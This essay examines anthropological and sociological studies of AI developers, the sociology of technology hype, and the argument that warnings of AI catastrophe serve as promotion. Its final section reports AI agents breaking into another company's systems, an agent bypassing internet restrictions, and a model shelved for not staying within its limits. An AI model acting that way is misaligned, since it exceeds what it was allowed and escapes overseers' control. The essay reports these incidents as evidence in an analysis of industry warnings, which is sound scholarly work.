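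Engdahl also followed the making of a benchmark (a standard set of test cases for comparing models) that covered everyday human activities. Before anyone could score a model, the researchers had to agree on what counted as a daily activity, how to record it and how to label the recordings. They then had to keep everyone to the agreement. A model's score on such a test is a single number, but it depends on all these decisions.

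A forecaster who takes a rising score to mean rising ability at the activity itself could therefore make the same mistake as the engineer who left out the phone call. Engdahl does not show that forecasters do this. He studied people who make benchmarks, and they know better than most how many compromises go into one.

The builders of expert systems in the 1980s knew what was in them because they had put it there. The researchers Engdahl studied, however, worked with models that were opaque to them, and someone who doesn't know what a model has learned can underestimate it as easily as overestimate it. Forsythe's mechanism predicts mainly excessive optimism about the technology. For systems that learn, it predicts at most that people will misjudge the parts of a job they haven't looked at.

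### An unusually reflective laboratory

Before ChatGPT made the field famous, the anthropologist Emanuel Moss studied researchers who applied machine learning to business problems. In his dissertation, *The Objective Function* (2021), he asks how machine learning gained authority in so many areas of life. Writing for CaMP Anthropology, he describes how one laboratory chose the subject of its next research report. The members took turns as author. All of them proposed topics in whiteboard exercises, investigated them and presented them to the group, which cut the list to a few finalists. The author then chose one.

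Moss took part in a report on multi-task learning, in which one model learns several tasks together. A researcher had described the technique in the 1990s, and it became the top choice about two decades later because companies had recently found uses for it and newer software made it easier to apply. On this account, people could prefer it without expecting AGI. A good deal of machine learning goes on without such expectations, whatever their effect on the industry as a whole.

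Moss calls machine intelligence "a deeply conservative project". In his view, it may threaten individual judges, doctors and loan officers, but it preserves the power of courts, hospitals and banks because researchers choose questions that extend that power. He adds that the field acknowledges harms in its own work on ethics but resists accountability to outsiders. The whiteboard exercises support a more modest claim, that researchers prefer problems for which they already have tools and customers. Showing who gains power as a result would require evidence from courts and banks, not just from a laboratory.

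He says he was lucky to find this site because its researchers were unusually reflective about what they did. He thinks many of the social processes he wanted to study would otherwise have stayed hidden from him. A laboratory whose members discuss their assumptions on a whiteboard is easier to study than most, but it may also be unrepresentative.

### Spencer Kaplan among Bay Area developers

Spencer Kaplan, a doctoral candidate in anthropology at Yale, studies the grand expectations themselves, as Beth Singler has done in her fieldwork on AI and religion. In *Encoding the Future*, the summary of a fieldwork grant, Kaplan (2024) describes two futures that circulate among researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area. In one, humanity flourishes because of AI, and in the other, AI destroys civilization. He planned to follow both through workplaces and social life, using participant observation,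 interviews and media analysis. Kaplan also writes that the project "will show" how ideas of the future influence the development of a technology he already calls harmful. Grant applicants have to write this way, but the summary describes planned research and doesn't report findings.

Kaplan's published essay on the fieldwork, CASTAC's *Technics in the Dust*, is about Burning Man, a week-long gathering in the Nevada desert. Many of the developers he met attended regularly and urged him to come, so he went in August 2024. Some 63,000 people were building a temporary city in the heat and dust. A software engineer he knew had helped design a network of pumps and monitors for his camp's drinking water. Kaplan came to see the event as practice at building a civilization, and when he returned to San Francisco he heard similar ambitions from people working on AI, who talked of reorganising society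 and perhaps taking humanity into space.

Kaplan reports that the developers take seriously what many outsiders regard as empty hype or hubris, and that they argue over elaborate scenarios and science fiction stories about the world they think they are making. This is useful evidence against the idea that developers say these things only to impress investors, but it doesn't show whether the scenarios are any good.

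He is more careful about causes than many writers on Silicon Valley. He suggests that Burning Man and AI research share an outlook that appeals to the same people and may have common roots in the region, but he does not claim that Burning Man teaches AI researchers to think on this scale. Even a shared outlook is difficult to test for, since many of the 63,000 attendees presumably have no particular view about AGI, and some people who expect it soon would not want to attend.

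According to his profile at New York University's Institute for Public Knowledge, Spencer Kaplan's dissertation examines a tension among AI developers, who build many of the most capable systems yet often describe them as beyond comprehension and control. Kaplan is following how they study and deploy these systems with techniques from the human sciences and the management of workers. He is still writing the dissertation, according to the Foresight Institute's page on him, and his other published articles are about blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies.

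### Jasmine Sun's reporting

Journalists publish sooner than academic ethnographers. Jasmine Sun, who lives in San Francisco and goes to the AI industry's parties and conferences, calls her work an "anthropology of disruption". In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, she described hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading laboratories, some of them her friends. When she asked what they would tell an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school, almost all of them had no idea. By her account, most people she knows in the industry expect mass job losses within a few years.

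Sun also asked why they kept building something they thought might do so much harm. Many hoped for an end to disease and drudgery. Others thought somebody would build AGI anyway, so they might as well help make it safer and own some of it. A few influential people told her they were indifferent to whether humans stayed in control, or even preferred that humans lose it. One man at a conference worried that "the monkeys", meaning people, might still be in charge after AGI. Sun stresses that such views are uncommon.

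Sun's long acquaintance with the people she writes about helps her interpret remarks that are partly jokes. Young workers talk about a "permanent underclass" of people who own no part of AI and will have no economic leverage once machines do the work. Sun says that most of them don't believe in it literally, but she has also met many young workers who took jobs at AI laboratories because they feared ending up in it. Researchers who relied on a survey question about literal belief might record a "no" and miss that fear.

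She may still be overstating the influence of the fear. A friend told her that about half of her cohort of doctoral students at Berkeley had decided to finish early and join AI laboratories. But high salaries would attract even students who had never heard of the permanent underclass. Interviewing the students who stayed would help separate the effect of the fear from that of the pay, since they presumably knew about both.

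Sun's access may well be better than Kaplan's, but the two have different obligations to the reader. An ethnographer is supposed to explain how she chose her sites and interviewees, keep systematic notes, consider how her presence affected what she saw, and defend the result before other specialists. Engdahl's thesis, for example, lists his interviews and the events he attended in an appendix. As a journalist, Sun can say "almost everyone" without saying how many people that was or how she found them. Her scheduled conversations lasted an hour each, long enough to learn how a researcher justifies his job to a journalist but not to see what he does when an experiment goes badly.

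According to a summary by her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, Sun consults companies, academics, policy people, both political parties and independent experts as a safeguard, and takes a claim more seriously when many of them agree. This is a sensible way to check claims about what AI can do, provided that the sources haven't all copied one another. It is less helpful for judging a researcher's private motives, because sources such as congressional aides know no more about those than she does.

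### Getting in

Anthropologists traditionally studied people with less power than themselves, and they call research on people with more power "studying up". Forsythe, who wrote an essay on the ethics and politics of this change, depended on people who could turn her away and who would read what she wrote. She had an unusual advantage because both her parents had worked in computing and her father had founded Stanford's computer science department. Kaplan had worked at an AI start-up. Engdahl thanks the researchers who let him follow their work and says their willingness made his thesis possible.

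Each of these researchers saw only what somebody had agreed to show them. Companies that are racing competitors or have something to hide can refuse access, so the published record probably leans towards groups that are open or confident. A company can also require a researcher to sign a confidentiality agreement, which may prevent her from publishing the most interesting things she learns. Internships pose the same problem. Sun's promise not to identify her sources let them speak freely, but it also prevents anyone else from asking them what they meant or whether they were joking.

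The fieldwork covers few sites, most of them in the United States. Anthropologists also study AI in other countries. Cearns, for example, describes research on a Buddhist memorial service in Japan for more than a hundred robotic dogs, but this research concerns people who live with machines rather than those who build them. More fieldwork among builders in China would be especially valuable. If engineers there who have never heard of LessWrong or Burning Man expect AGI as soon as Californians do, then neither is necessary for the belief. Sun spent weeks interviewing people in China and, according to Qureshi, concluded that the country embraces AI out of pragmatism and a sense that technology follows a fixed course, rather than optimism.

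Fieldwork also lags behind the technology, because it takes a year or more and writing takes longer, while companies replace their models within months. None of the people whom Turkle, Forsythe or Helmreich studied had used a system like today's, and Moss's researchers had not yet seen ChatGPT, so their beliefs are of little help in judging whether current expectations respond to current evidence. The older studies are still useful for comparison. If builders in 1985 and builders now make the same kind of mistake about very different programs, the cause is more likely to lie in how builders work than in a particular technique.

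### What a year in the laboratory can establish

Ethnographers are good at finding out what people mean by a phrase like "permanent underclass", and what they do, as with Moss's whiteboard. They can also suggest a mechanism that nobody would have thought to put in a questionnaire. Forsythe's is the best example, because she described it in enough detail for others to look for it elsewhere. A single well-documented case can also refute a sweeping claim. For example, a few developers who plainly believe the industry's talk of transforming civilization are enough to disprove the claim that none do.

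A few cases can't show how common a belief is. Suppose an ethnographer gets to know ten developers, and eight of them expect AGI within five years. Most developers may expect the same, or those who do may be more willing to talk to her or go to more parties. Another year with the same ten would tell her much more about them but would hardly help her decide which explanation is right.

The causes of a belief are even harder to establish. An ethnographer who followed Joan, the engineer who expects AGI soon, would find the shares, the flatmates, the old paper by Good and the improving models all present in her life. Any of them might sustain her belief, and watching her more closely wouldn't show which ones do. It would help to find engineers who have the flatmates but not the shares, or to observe Joan when the models stop improving. The ethnographer should also observe Joan's old professor,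 who thinks AGI is a century away, to see whether he changes his mind when a new model passes his exam.

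## Hype as a shared expectation that brings in money and people

Joan, the engineer who expects AGI within five years, shares that expectation with investors, ministers and journalists she has never met. A researcher who spent a year in her laboratory would not learn how they all came to hold it. Sociologists of hype trace the expectation from a product launch to a newspaper, an investment committee and a government budget, and study what people do because of it.

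Hype is a shared, publicly promoted expectation about a technology that goes beyond the evidence. An inventor's private overestimate of his machine becomes hype only when others share it and someone promotes it. An expectation that the evidence fully supports isn't hype, even if it is widely promoted.

Hype differs from lying because people can hype a technology and believe every word, as the developers Kaplan met seem to. Others may not care whether what they say is true. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything ◕‿◕*, compares hypers to people with this indifference, whom the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitters. Still others regard exaggeration as a convention that everyone in business understands. In their book *After Hype*, Pollock and Williams (2026) quote an informant who told them, "If you're not hyping, you don't know the game."

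In a speculative bubble, buyers pay far more for an asset than it is worth, often because they hope to resell it for even more. Pollock and Williams argue that every bubble involves hype, but that hype can fade or mature without a crash. Prices can also collapse even when the technology works, as they did after 2000, when investors in internet companies lost fortunes while the internet kept growing.

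Whether a prediction was hype depends on the evidence people had when they made it. To make a well-founded forecast, a forecaster states what will happen, by when and how probably, and has evidence to justify that probability. The outcome is not a reliable test, because a hyped claim can come true by luck, and when a forecaster rightly gives a 70% chance of rain, it should still stay dry on three such days in ten.

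Researchers do not all use the word "hype" this way. Pollock and Williams treat it as a surge of attention, excitement and expectation. Following Bloor, they want scholars to study it symmetrically, without deciding beforehand whether the promises are true. Bareis includes "exaggerated and implausible" in his definition. A researcher using Pollock and Williams's definition can study the smartphone and the flying taxi in the same way, but one using Bareis's must first show that the promise was implausible, which takes engineering evidence that a study of rhetoric doesn't supply. A symmetrical study can show how an expectation spread, but a researcher must still compare that expectation with the evidence before calling it hype in the sense used here.

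### Why doubters join in

The sociology of expectations is research on how statements about a technology's future attract money, people and policy in the present. Harro van Lente, one of its founders, described the basic cycle in 1993. Somebody makes a broad promise, and interested funders and users turn it into requirements, such as a working prototype in three years. The developers then owe results to the people who paid. When the results come in, or fail to, everyone revises the promise, and money and staff arrive or leave.

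Nik Brown, Mads Borup, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente developed this into a research programme in the 2000s. They thought inflated promises should be taken seriously, since a new technology has little to show at the start and its promoters may need some hype to get a hearing. Such promises give researchers time to work before anyone can judge them. People who have never met can also use the promises to decide what to work on, so that a chip designer, a programmer and a university can prepare for the same future.

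Rivals then have a reason to join even if they doubt the promise. Suppose joining the race costs a company $1 billion, while staying out costs it $10 billion in lost business if the technology works and nothing if it fails. If the company thinks the technology has a 20% chance of working, staying out costs $2 billion on average. The company should therefore join if doing so would protect that business, even though it thinks the technology will probably fail. Geoffrey Hinton described a similar pressure in a New York Times interview that Bareis quotes. Hinton, who then worked at Google, said Google had to compete once Microsoft had put a chatbot in its search engine.

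Each company that invests in AI makes the promise look more credible to the next. Introducing a podcast on this research, Hendrix (2026) says in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* that the vast investment in AI both requires hype and makes it grow. When a company invests because a rival did, its spending is not independent evidence that AGI is near, and may reveal more about its fear of competitors than about what its engineers expect.

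### The expert-systems boom

Expert systems, the technology Forsythe studied, went through the whole cycle. In 1980 the Digital Equipment Corporation began to use a program called R1, later XCON, to work out which components each customer's computer order needed. By 1986 the company estimated that XCON saved it about $40 million a year. This success at a narrow task started the boom and led to the much wider promise that programs could capture the knowledge of almost any expert.

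Japan's government launched its Fifth Generation project in 1982, a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason and converse. Rivals felt they had to respond. American companies formed a research consortium, Britain set up the Alvey programme, and in 1983 the US defence research agency DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Start-ups sold expert-system software and special computers for running it, and large companies hired knowledge engineers.

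The money came with obligations. DARPA had justified its programme to Congress and the armed forces by promising a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. Companies that had bought expert systems wanted savings like XCON's. But XCON itself grew to thousands of rules, which staff had to keep revising as the products changed, and many companies had no task that suited the method as well as XCON's did.

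In 1987 the market for the specialized computers collapsed, largely because cheaper general-purpose machines could run the same programs. DARPA cut its support for AI soon afterwards. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without producing computers that could converse. Useful expert systems stayed in service, often under plainer names, but the label "AI" made it harder to raise funds.

Not everyone believed the promoters. Other governments had a reason to spend in response to Japan's plan whether or not they believed in it, much like the company with the 20% estimate. In 1984, while the boom was still growing, the AI researchers Roger Schank and Drew McDermott warned colleagues at the field's main American conference that inflated expectations could cause funding to collapse.

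### Who is surest?

Schank and McDermott knew the programs firsthand and were more worried than many of the people paying for them. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found a similar pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his study of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures had doubts about them because they knew how many assumptions went into them. Officials who supported the missiles but did not produce the figures trusted the figures. People committed to a rival weapon, such as the manned bomber, doubted them most. MacKenzie used the term "certainty trough" for the dip in a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, where the line starts fairly high, falls for supporters outside the work and rises again for opponents.

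AI partly fits this pattern. The researchers Engdahl watched knew what compromises had gone into their benchmark, while an investor sees only a rising score. An investor who has put a fund's money into AI is a good example of a committed outsider. But the heads of AI companies are often both close to the research and committed to its success, and many of the engineers Jasmine Sun talked to expected drastic change and were not urging their employers to be cautious.

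Working closely on a technology may not make people doubt it. In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen reported that some climate modellers had grown attached to their models and were less able to see their faults than scientists in neighbouring fields. AI engineers could have the same trouble with systems they have spent years building.

MacKenzie's trough is also harder to apply to AGI because AGI, unlike the missiles he studied, doesn't exist. An engineer who trains models knows a great deal about where they fail, but a date for AGI also depends on the supply of chips and electricity, on investors' patience and on ideas that nobody has had yet. She is an outsider on most of these, and quite possibly a committed one. Testing the trough properly would require asking engineers, executives, investors and critics for a range of dates and comparing how wide the ranges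 are. Average dates wouldn't measure certainty, because a person can be very sure that AGI is a century away.

### Wild and tamed hype

Since the 1980s, firms have made a business of judging technological promises. Their best-known product is the Hype Cycle chart, which Jackie Fenn of the research firm Gartner introduced in 1995. On the chart, expectations climb to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then rise to a modest plateau, where the technology is useful. Arie Rip, who studies science and technology, called the chart "plainly wrong" as a description of what happens. Pollock and Williams reply that managers use it to time their purchases, so it influences the market whether or not it is accurate. The chart also helps sellers of disappointing products by making disappointment look like a normal stage on the way to success.

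Pollock and Williams call hype "tamed" when specialist analysts examine and rank it, and "wild" when bold claims circulate without that scrutiny, as in the dotcom boom of the late 1990s. One of their examples of taming is Juvo, a start-up that used records of mobile-phone payments to give poor people a financial identity. Analysts struggled to classify it because it combined credit scoring with phone software. Juvo hired advisers who specialise in dealing with analysts, and together they invented a category for it, "Financial Identity as a Service". The analysts endorsed the category, and an article in Forbes and interest from Mastercard followed. Such advisers also tell clients to avoid phrases such as "game changer" and "we have no competitors".

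Taming made Juvo's promise easier to compare with others, but not obviously more accurate. The later chapter *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype* describes analysts who ask start-ups for paying customers and check at each meeting whether the evidence has improved. This is a real constraint, but by the chapter's own account, companies also learn to shape their stories to the rankings, the rankings can set off new speculation, and there is no substantial evidence so far that taming restrains wild hype.

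An AI company that sells software for processing invoices has to satisfy analysts of this sort. They have much less influence over a company that promises AGI, because no customer has bought AGI and there is nothing to compare it with. The boldest expectations about AI are therefore mostly wild, even when the same company's ordinary products are assessed in every industry ranking.

### ChatGPT in the newspapers

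Bareis reconstructed how excitement over ChatGPT built up after its release in November 2022. He examined the websites of six chatbots, including archived versions, along with public statements by 17 prominent figures and 86 New York Times articles published up to August 2024. He identified four components in the story these sources formed together.

Bareis calls the first component "strategic ignorance", by which he means that companies presented a word-predicting program as a store of knowledge. An early ChatGPT page, for example, invited users to "Ask me anything". The second, "the weird and eerie", was fascination with the chatbots' stranger behaviour. The journalist Kevin Roose, for instance, published a conversation in which Microsoft's chatbot urged him to leave his wife. The third, "the battle", was the story of a race between technology giants. The newspaper promoted this story more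 than the companies did, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told it that the word "race" sometimes concerned him. The last, "crossing the line of the normal", was talk of salvation or apocalypse, which Bareis thinks peaked with the open letters of 2023. The term "criti-hype" expresses a suspicion that such warnings work as promotion, but that is a separate dispute.

The study explains well how these components reinforced one another. A chatbot that seems all-knowing is more frightening when it misbehaves, and a race to build it is more exciting when humanity's future is at stake. Bareis does not blame the companies alone, because journalists, politicians and readers all helped spread the story.

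Bareis's study is weaker on motive and scale. He selected the speakers for their prominence and the articles for their focus on chatbots, so he can't say what share of all coverage told this story. The 17 speakers include worried scientists as well as executives, but not LeCun or any comparably prominent sceptic. The word "strategic" implies intention, which a web page rarely proves. Bareis also found the pages for Google's, IBM's and Mistral's chatbots more sober. He acknowledges that he used no financial data, so the study doesn't trace how the excitement turned into investment.

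Bareis argues that even criticizing a hyped claim's plausibility adds to the attention that sustains it, and that critics should ignore hypers or attack their standing to speak. This advice is also open to Lewis's complaint about Bulverism. It might reduce the attention, but critics who followed it would never find out which of the claims were true.

Newspaper coverage of AI had been much calmer shortly before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed 208 articles on AI published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. Most articles used neither the language of hype nor that of disappointment, though disappointment was more common than hype. Only five articles mentioned mass unemployment.

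The exception was coverage in which people discussed their own products. Of the 52 articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI system under discussion, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 12% of the 41 that cited no such person. University researchers who worked on a system counted as having a stake, and they also tended to speak well of it, which is not what one would expect from the certainty trough. But they were speaking to reporters, and MacKenzie's engineers may have been franker with him than they would have been with the press.

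The difference between 71% and 12% doesn't measure how far sources sway reporters, because an article's topic affects both whom it quotes and what it covers. An article about a new product will naturally quote its maker and describe what it does, while one about biased software will quote the critics. Reporters also added objections of their own, which is why costs still dominated in about a fifth of the articles that cited only interested parties.

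Vicsek and colleagues also counted articles about AI from 2010 to 2024. The number peaked in 2019, fell, and then rose sharply in 2023, unlike the single peak on Gartner's chart. The dip suggests that sober coverage is not necessarily reliable. In mid-2022 newspapers were telling readers to lower their expectations, and within six months they were covering the most popular chatbot ever released.

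### Spending and profits in 2026

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% on the year before, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Much of this is for data centres, but the total also includes spending on other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. The AI laboratories' revenue has also grown very fast. Anthropic's passed $65 billion a year, according to one unnamed source in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026), and OpenAI's was close to $70 billion, according to unnamed sources in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026). Both figures project recent sales over a full year and are not money already received.

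Companies that buy AI report less dramatic results. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Across US firms of all sizes, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026). *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes research by economists who found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

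The laboratories' revenue makes it harder to treat the gap between $725 billion and 37% as proof that AI is overhyped, because customers are paying for something. They may be paying out of fear of being left behind, as in the 1980s, but fear is a less convincing explanation when they keep renewing. Flat profits are also ambiguous. If every firm in an industry uses the same effective tool, competition may force them to pass the savings on to their own customers, leaving profits unchanged.

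### When a promise falls due

A gap between spending and results shows hype only if the results should have arrived by now. Factories began to install electric motors in the 1880s, but large gains in productivity came only in the 1920s, after owners redesigned their buildings around the motors. A survey in 1900 would have made electricity look like hype. McKinsey's 37% figure is evidence against a promise that AI would raise most firms' profits by August 2026, but it is weak evidence about a promise for 2030.

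Promoters can also use waiting as an excuse, because a promise without a date can never be shown to have failed. Critics can hold them to any dates they have given, and can fairly complain when there are none. The equipment's limited life also sets a rough deadline. If everything the four companies bought for $725 billion lasted five years, they would need about $145 billion a year from it to recover the cost, before paying for electricity or staff. Buildings last longer than five years, but chips may not. The reported annual revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic add up to about $135 billion, only part of which goes to those four companies, and next year's spending will add to the amount they need to recover. The investment can pay off only if revenue keeps growing quickly for several years, which is uncertain.

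Deadlines help less when an expectation brings about what it predicts. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast from a handful of data points that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular rate. Chip companies came to plan their products around that rate because each assumed its rivals would keep to it. Their work helped make the forecast true. The engineering evidence available in 1965 did not justify the forecast. But how people will respond to a forecast also affects whether it is likely to come true, so anyone who had foreseen the companies' response would have had good reason to believe Moore.

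A chief executive who predicts AGI within five years could defend himself in the same way, by arguing that the prediction will attract the money needed to produce AGI. This defence works only if a lack of money is what is holding AGI back. The builders of expert systems had plenty of money but still could not give their programs the knowledge that doctors never put into words. Pollock and Williams offer a milder version of the defence, borrowed from the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that people often start great projects because they underestimate the difficulties, and then find the ingenuity to overcome them. This does happen, but it is easy to overestimate how often, because historians write less about the projects that failed.

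Disbelief in AI can also be self-fulfilling. If enough investors decide that AI is overhyped and withdraw their money, laboratories will abandon research that might have succeeded. The doubters would then seem to have been right, although nobody would have learned whether AGI was possible.

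## Are warnings of catastrophe a form of promotion?

People who sell AI have an obvious reason to promise abundance. Some critics think these sellers also profit from predicting disaster, because an investor who hears that a machine could end civilization may conclude that the machine is very capable. If these critics are right, the public should discount the industry's warnings as well as its promises.

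### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He meant criticism that accepts a promoter's claims about a technology's power and turns them into warnings. One of his examples was criticism of social media. Technology companies told advertisers that they could steer people's behaviour, and the film *The Social Dilemma* and Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* warned the public about this power. Vinsel thought the critics should first have asked whether the companies had it. He made similar complaints about alarm over gene editing and over robots taking everyone's jobs. He used the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared with our actual ones.

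Vinsel accused these critics of credulity, not dishonesty, and he was writing mostly about outsiders rather than companies that warn about their own products. Others soon used the word more broadly. Vice, introducing a podcast with Vinsel, applied it to experts who fear that AGI will fire nuclear weapons or turn us all into paperclips.

A warning is criti-hype only if the promoter's claims go beyond the evidence, and whether they do can change over time. Warnings that AI would help criminals carry out major cyberattacks might have qualified in 2021. By October 2026, Anthropic was listing such attacks as past events in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before it first sells shares to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

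### The argument in premises

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat people who promise a machine paradise and people who dread a machine apocalypse as two sides of the same hype. The science writer Adam Becker argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that technology billionaires like grand visions of the future partly because the visions are good for business. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees talk of extinction as a diversion by people who are themselves investing heavily in AI, according to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. These writers differ in emphasis, but the argument they share can be put like this:

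1. To say that a product could exterminate humanity is to say that it is extremely powerful.
2. A reputation for power helps the product's makers with investors and regulators.
3. People issue the warnings, or the warnings survive, because they help in this way.
4. So the public should discount the warnings.

Warnings of catastrophe may influence regulation, because a government that compares AI to nuclear weapons may ask AI companies for advice, license only a few of them, and write rules for future systems instead of those already on sale.

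The first premise is true of some dangers but not others. Asbestos is deadly, but that doesn't make it impressive. A company that says its model might escape control is telling potential customers, such as banks, that the model is powerful, but also that it may not do what they want. Swoboda and colleagues add that some routes to catastrophe, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen, don't require an all-powerful machine.

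Still, Anthropic's prospectus contains a good example of what the critics mean, because the company presents the same capability as both a selling point and a hazard. It told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its model, Claude, helps build the next, which could give it an advantage over competitors, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. It also warned that models used this way could pass on flaws that would be hard to detect or fix, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports.

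Evidence for the second premise is thin. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, as warnings of extinction spread. But Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the warnings caused the investment, and suggest that ChatGPT caused both. They also note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so this article also has an author with a stake in the debate, but its point about ChatGPT doesn't depend on his motives.

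Meta is a difficult case for the second premise. It competes for many of the same investors and engineers, yet Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, dismissed much of the talk about AI's future powers as speculative. If warnings were such effective advertising, Meta would have had reason to issue them too. A defender of the argument could answer that warnings help some companies more than others. The State of AI argues that existential risk was for years an unusually cheap way for Anthropic to set itself apart as the laboratory that cared about safety. Meta had no such reputation to protect. This reply is plausible, but it narrows the argument from the whole industry to one company's brand.

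### Marketing, sincerity and selection

The third premise combines three different claims, which need different evidence.

The crudest version of this claim is that the warnings are deliberate marketing. On this view, an executive thinks extinction is fanciful but talks about it because it impresses people. To show this, a critic would need memos, private messages or colleagues' testimony revealing that the executive doesn't believe his public warnings. The available fieldwork offers some evidence against this. The researchers who spoke to Jasmine Sun off the record had no investors to impress, and many still thought they were building something that might do great harm. But most of them were not chief executives, so their views are only limited evidence of what executives believe.

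Alternatively, the speaker may be sincere and happen to profit. Suppose an executive has feared AI since she was a student. When she founds a company, she finds that her fear attracts donors, reporters and clever recruits, so she talks about it more often. Her listeners have reason to trust her belief less if these rewards stopped her from considering that she might be wrong, but not if they only made her speak up more. The best evidence would come from a period when the warnings stopped helping her or began to hurt her.

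Selection can make fear of extinction look more common than it is, even if every speaker is sincere. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI researchers fear extinction, and that reporters quote 30 of those 100 but only 18 of the other 900. Nearly two-thirds of the researchers quoted will be afraid, compared with a tenth of the profession. Detecting this kind of selection requires comparing the people whom companies and newspapers put forward with the profession as a whole. Finding it would be a reason to ignore the apparent majority, but not any particular researcher's argument.

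Companies can also discourage warnings. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that the company's agreements with staff stopped them from alerting the authorities to safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues cite this complaint as evidence that OpenAI was restricting talk of harm instead of exploiting it, but it could have been doing both. A company might welcome its chief executive's vague warning about superintelligence but fear an engineer's specific warning about a model customers already use.

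### Older warnings, disinterested critics

Butler, Wiener and Good warned about machines long before AI companies existed, so promotion can't explain where the fear came from. It could still explain why the fear spread after 2022, since advertising can popularize an old idea.

A more damaging objection is that many people who warn of catastrophe have nothing to sell, or want the selling to stop. Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise the industry freely. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build the technology it fears. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and several leaders of PauseAI, a protest group, support the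 statement, and they are very unlikely to be trying to raise Anthropic's share price.

The signatories include people who disagree about the danger. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who once wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one, signed. So did Guillaume Verdon, an accelerationist, and Émile Torres, a hostile critic of both accelerationists and effective altruists. Some of them may think Anthropic is advertising with a false alarm. The Center for AI Safety, which also organised the 2023 statement on extinction, thinks Anthropic is advertising too, but believes the warning is true. They can make the same accusation because a warning can be good publicity whether or not it is true.

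To establish the fourth premise, a critic therefore has to show that a company would give the same warnings about a harmless product, not only that it profits from them. Even that would discredit only the company. It would not weaken Soares's warnings unless they depended on the company's word. Several signatories run their own AI businesses, so their complaint about a competitor deserves some of the suspicion they direct at Anthropic.

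Disinterested warnings may also help the companies by accident, which is what Vinsel meant by criti-hype. A protester outside Anthropic's office might be helping the company in this way every week. That is at most a reason for her to choose her words carefully, and it gives no reason to doubt her sincerity or her evidence.

### Pauses before a share sale

A warning that costs a company money is good evidence that its executives believe it only if the cost exceeds the benefit. Suppose a hypothetical company loses $300 million by pausing training for two weeks, but the pause reassures investors enough that they pay $1 billion more for its shares. An executive who believed none of his own warnings would pause too. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a great deal to lose by slowing down, but also much to gain by seeming careful.

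*OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that within a fortnight in June, both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares. The companies gave up almost nothing by publishing the papers, and someone who didn't believe the warnings could have written them as easily as someone who did.

The pauses are better evidence. In August, after its agents had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI announced that it had halted part of its training for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, Axios, August 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI said it would stop all other training and tool use with its most capable models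 (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, Press Trust of India, September 2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

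OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even though customers were ready to buy it, which counts against the view that the warnings are only marketing. A cynic can reply that releasing an unruly model shortly before a share sale would have been worse for OpenAI than a delay. A company can also hold back a faulty product without believing that it threatens human survival. The decision therefore suggests that OpenAI took the test results seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about whether its leaders expect extinction.

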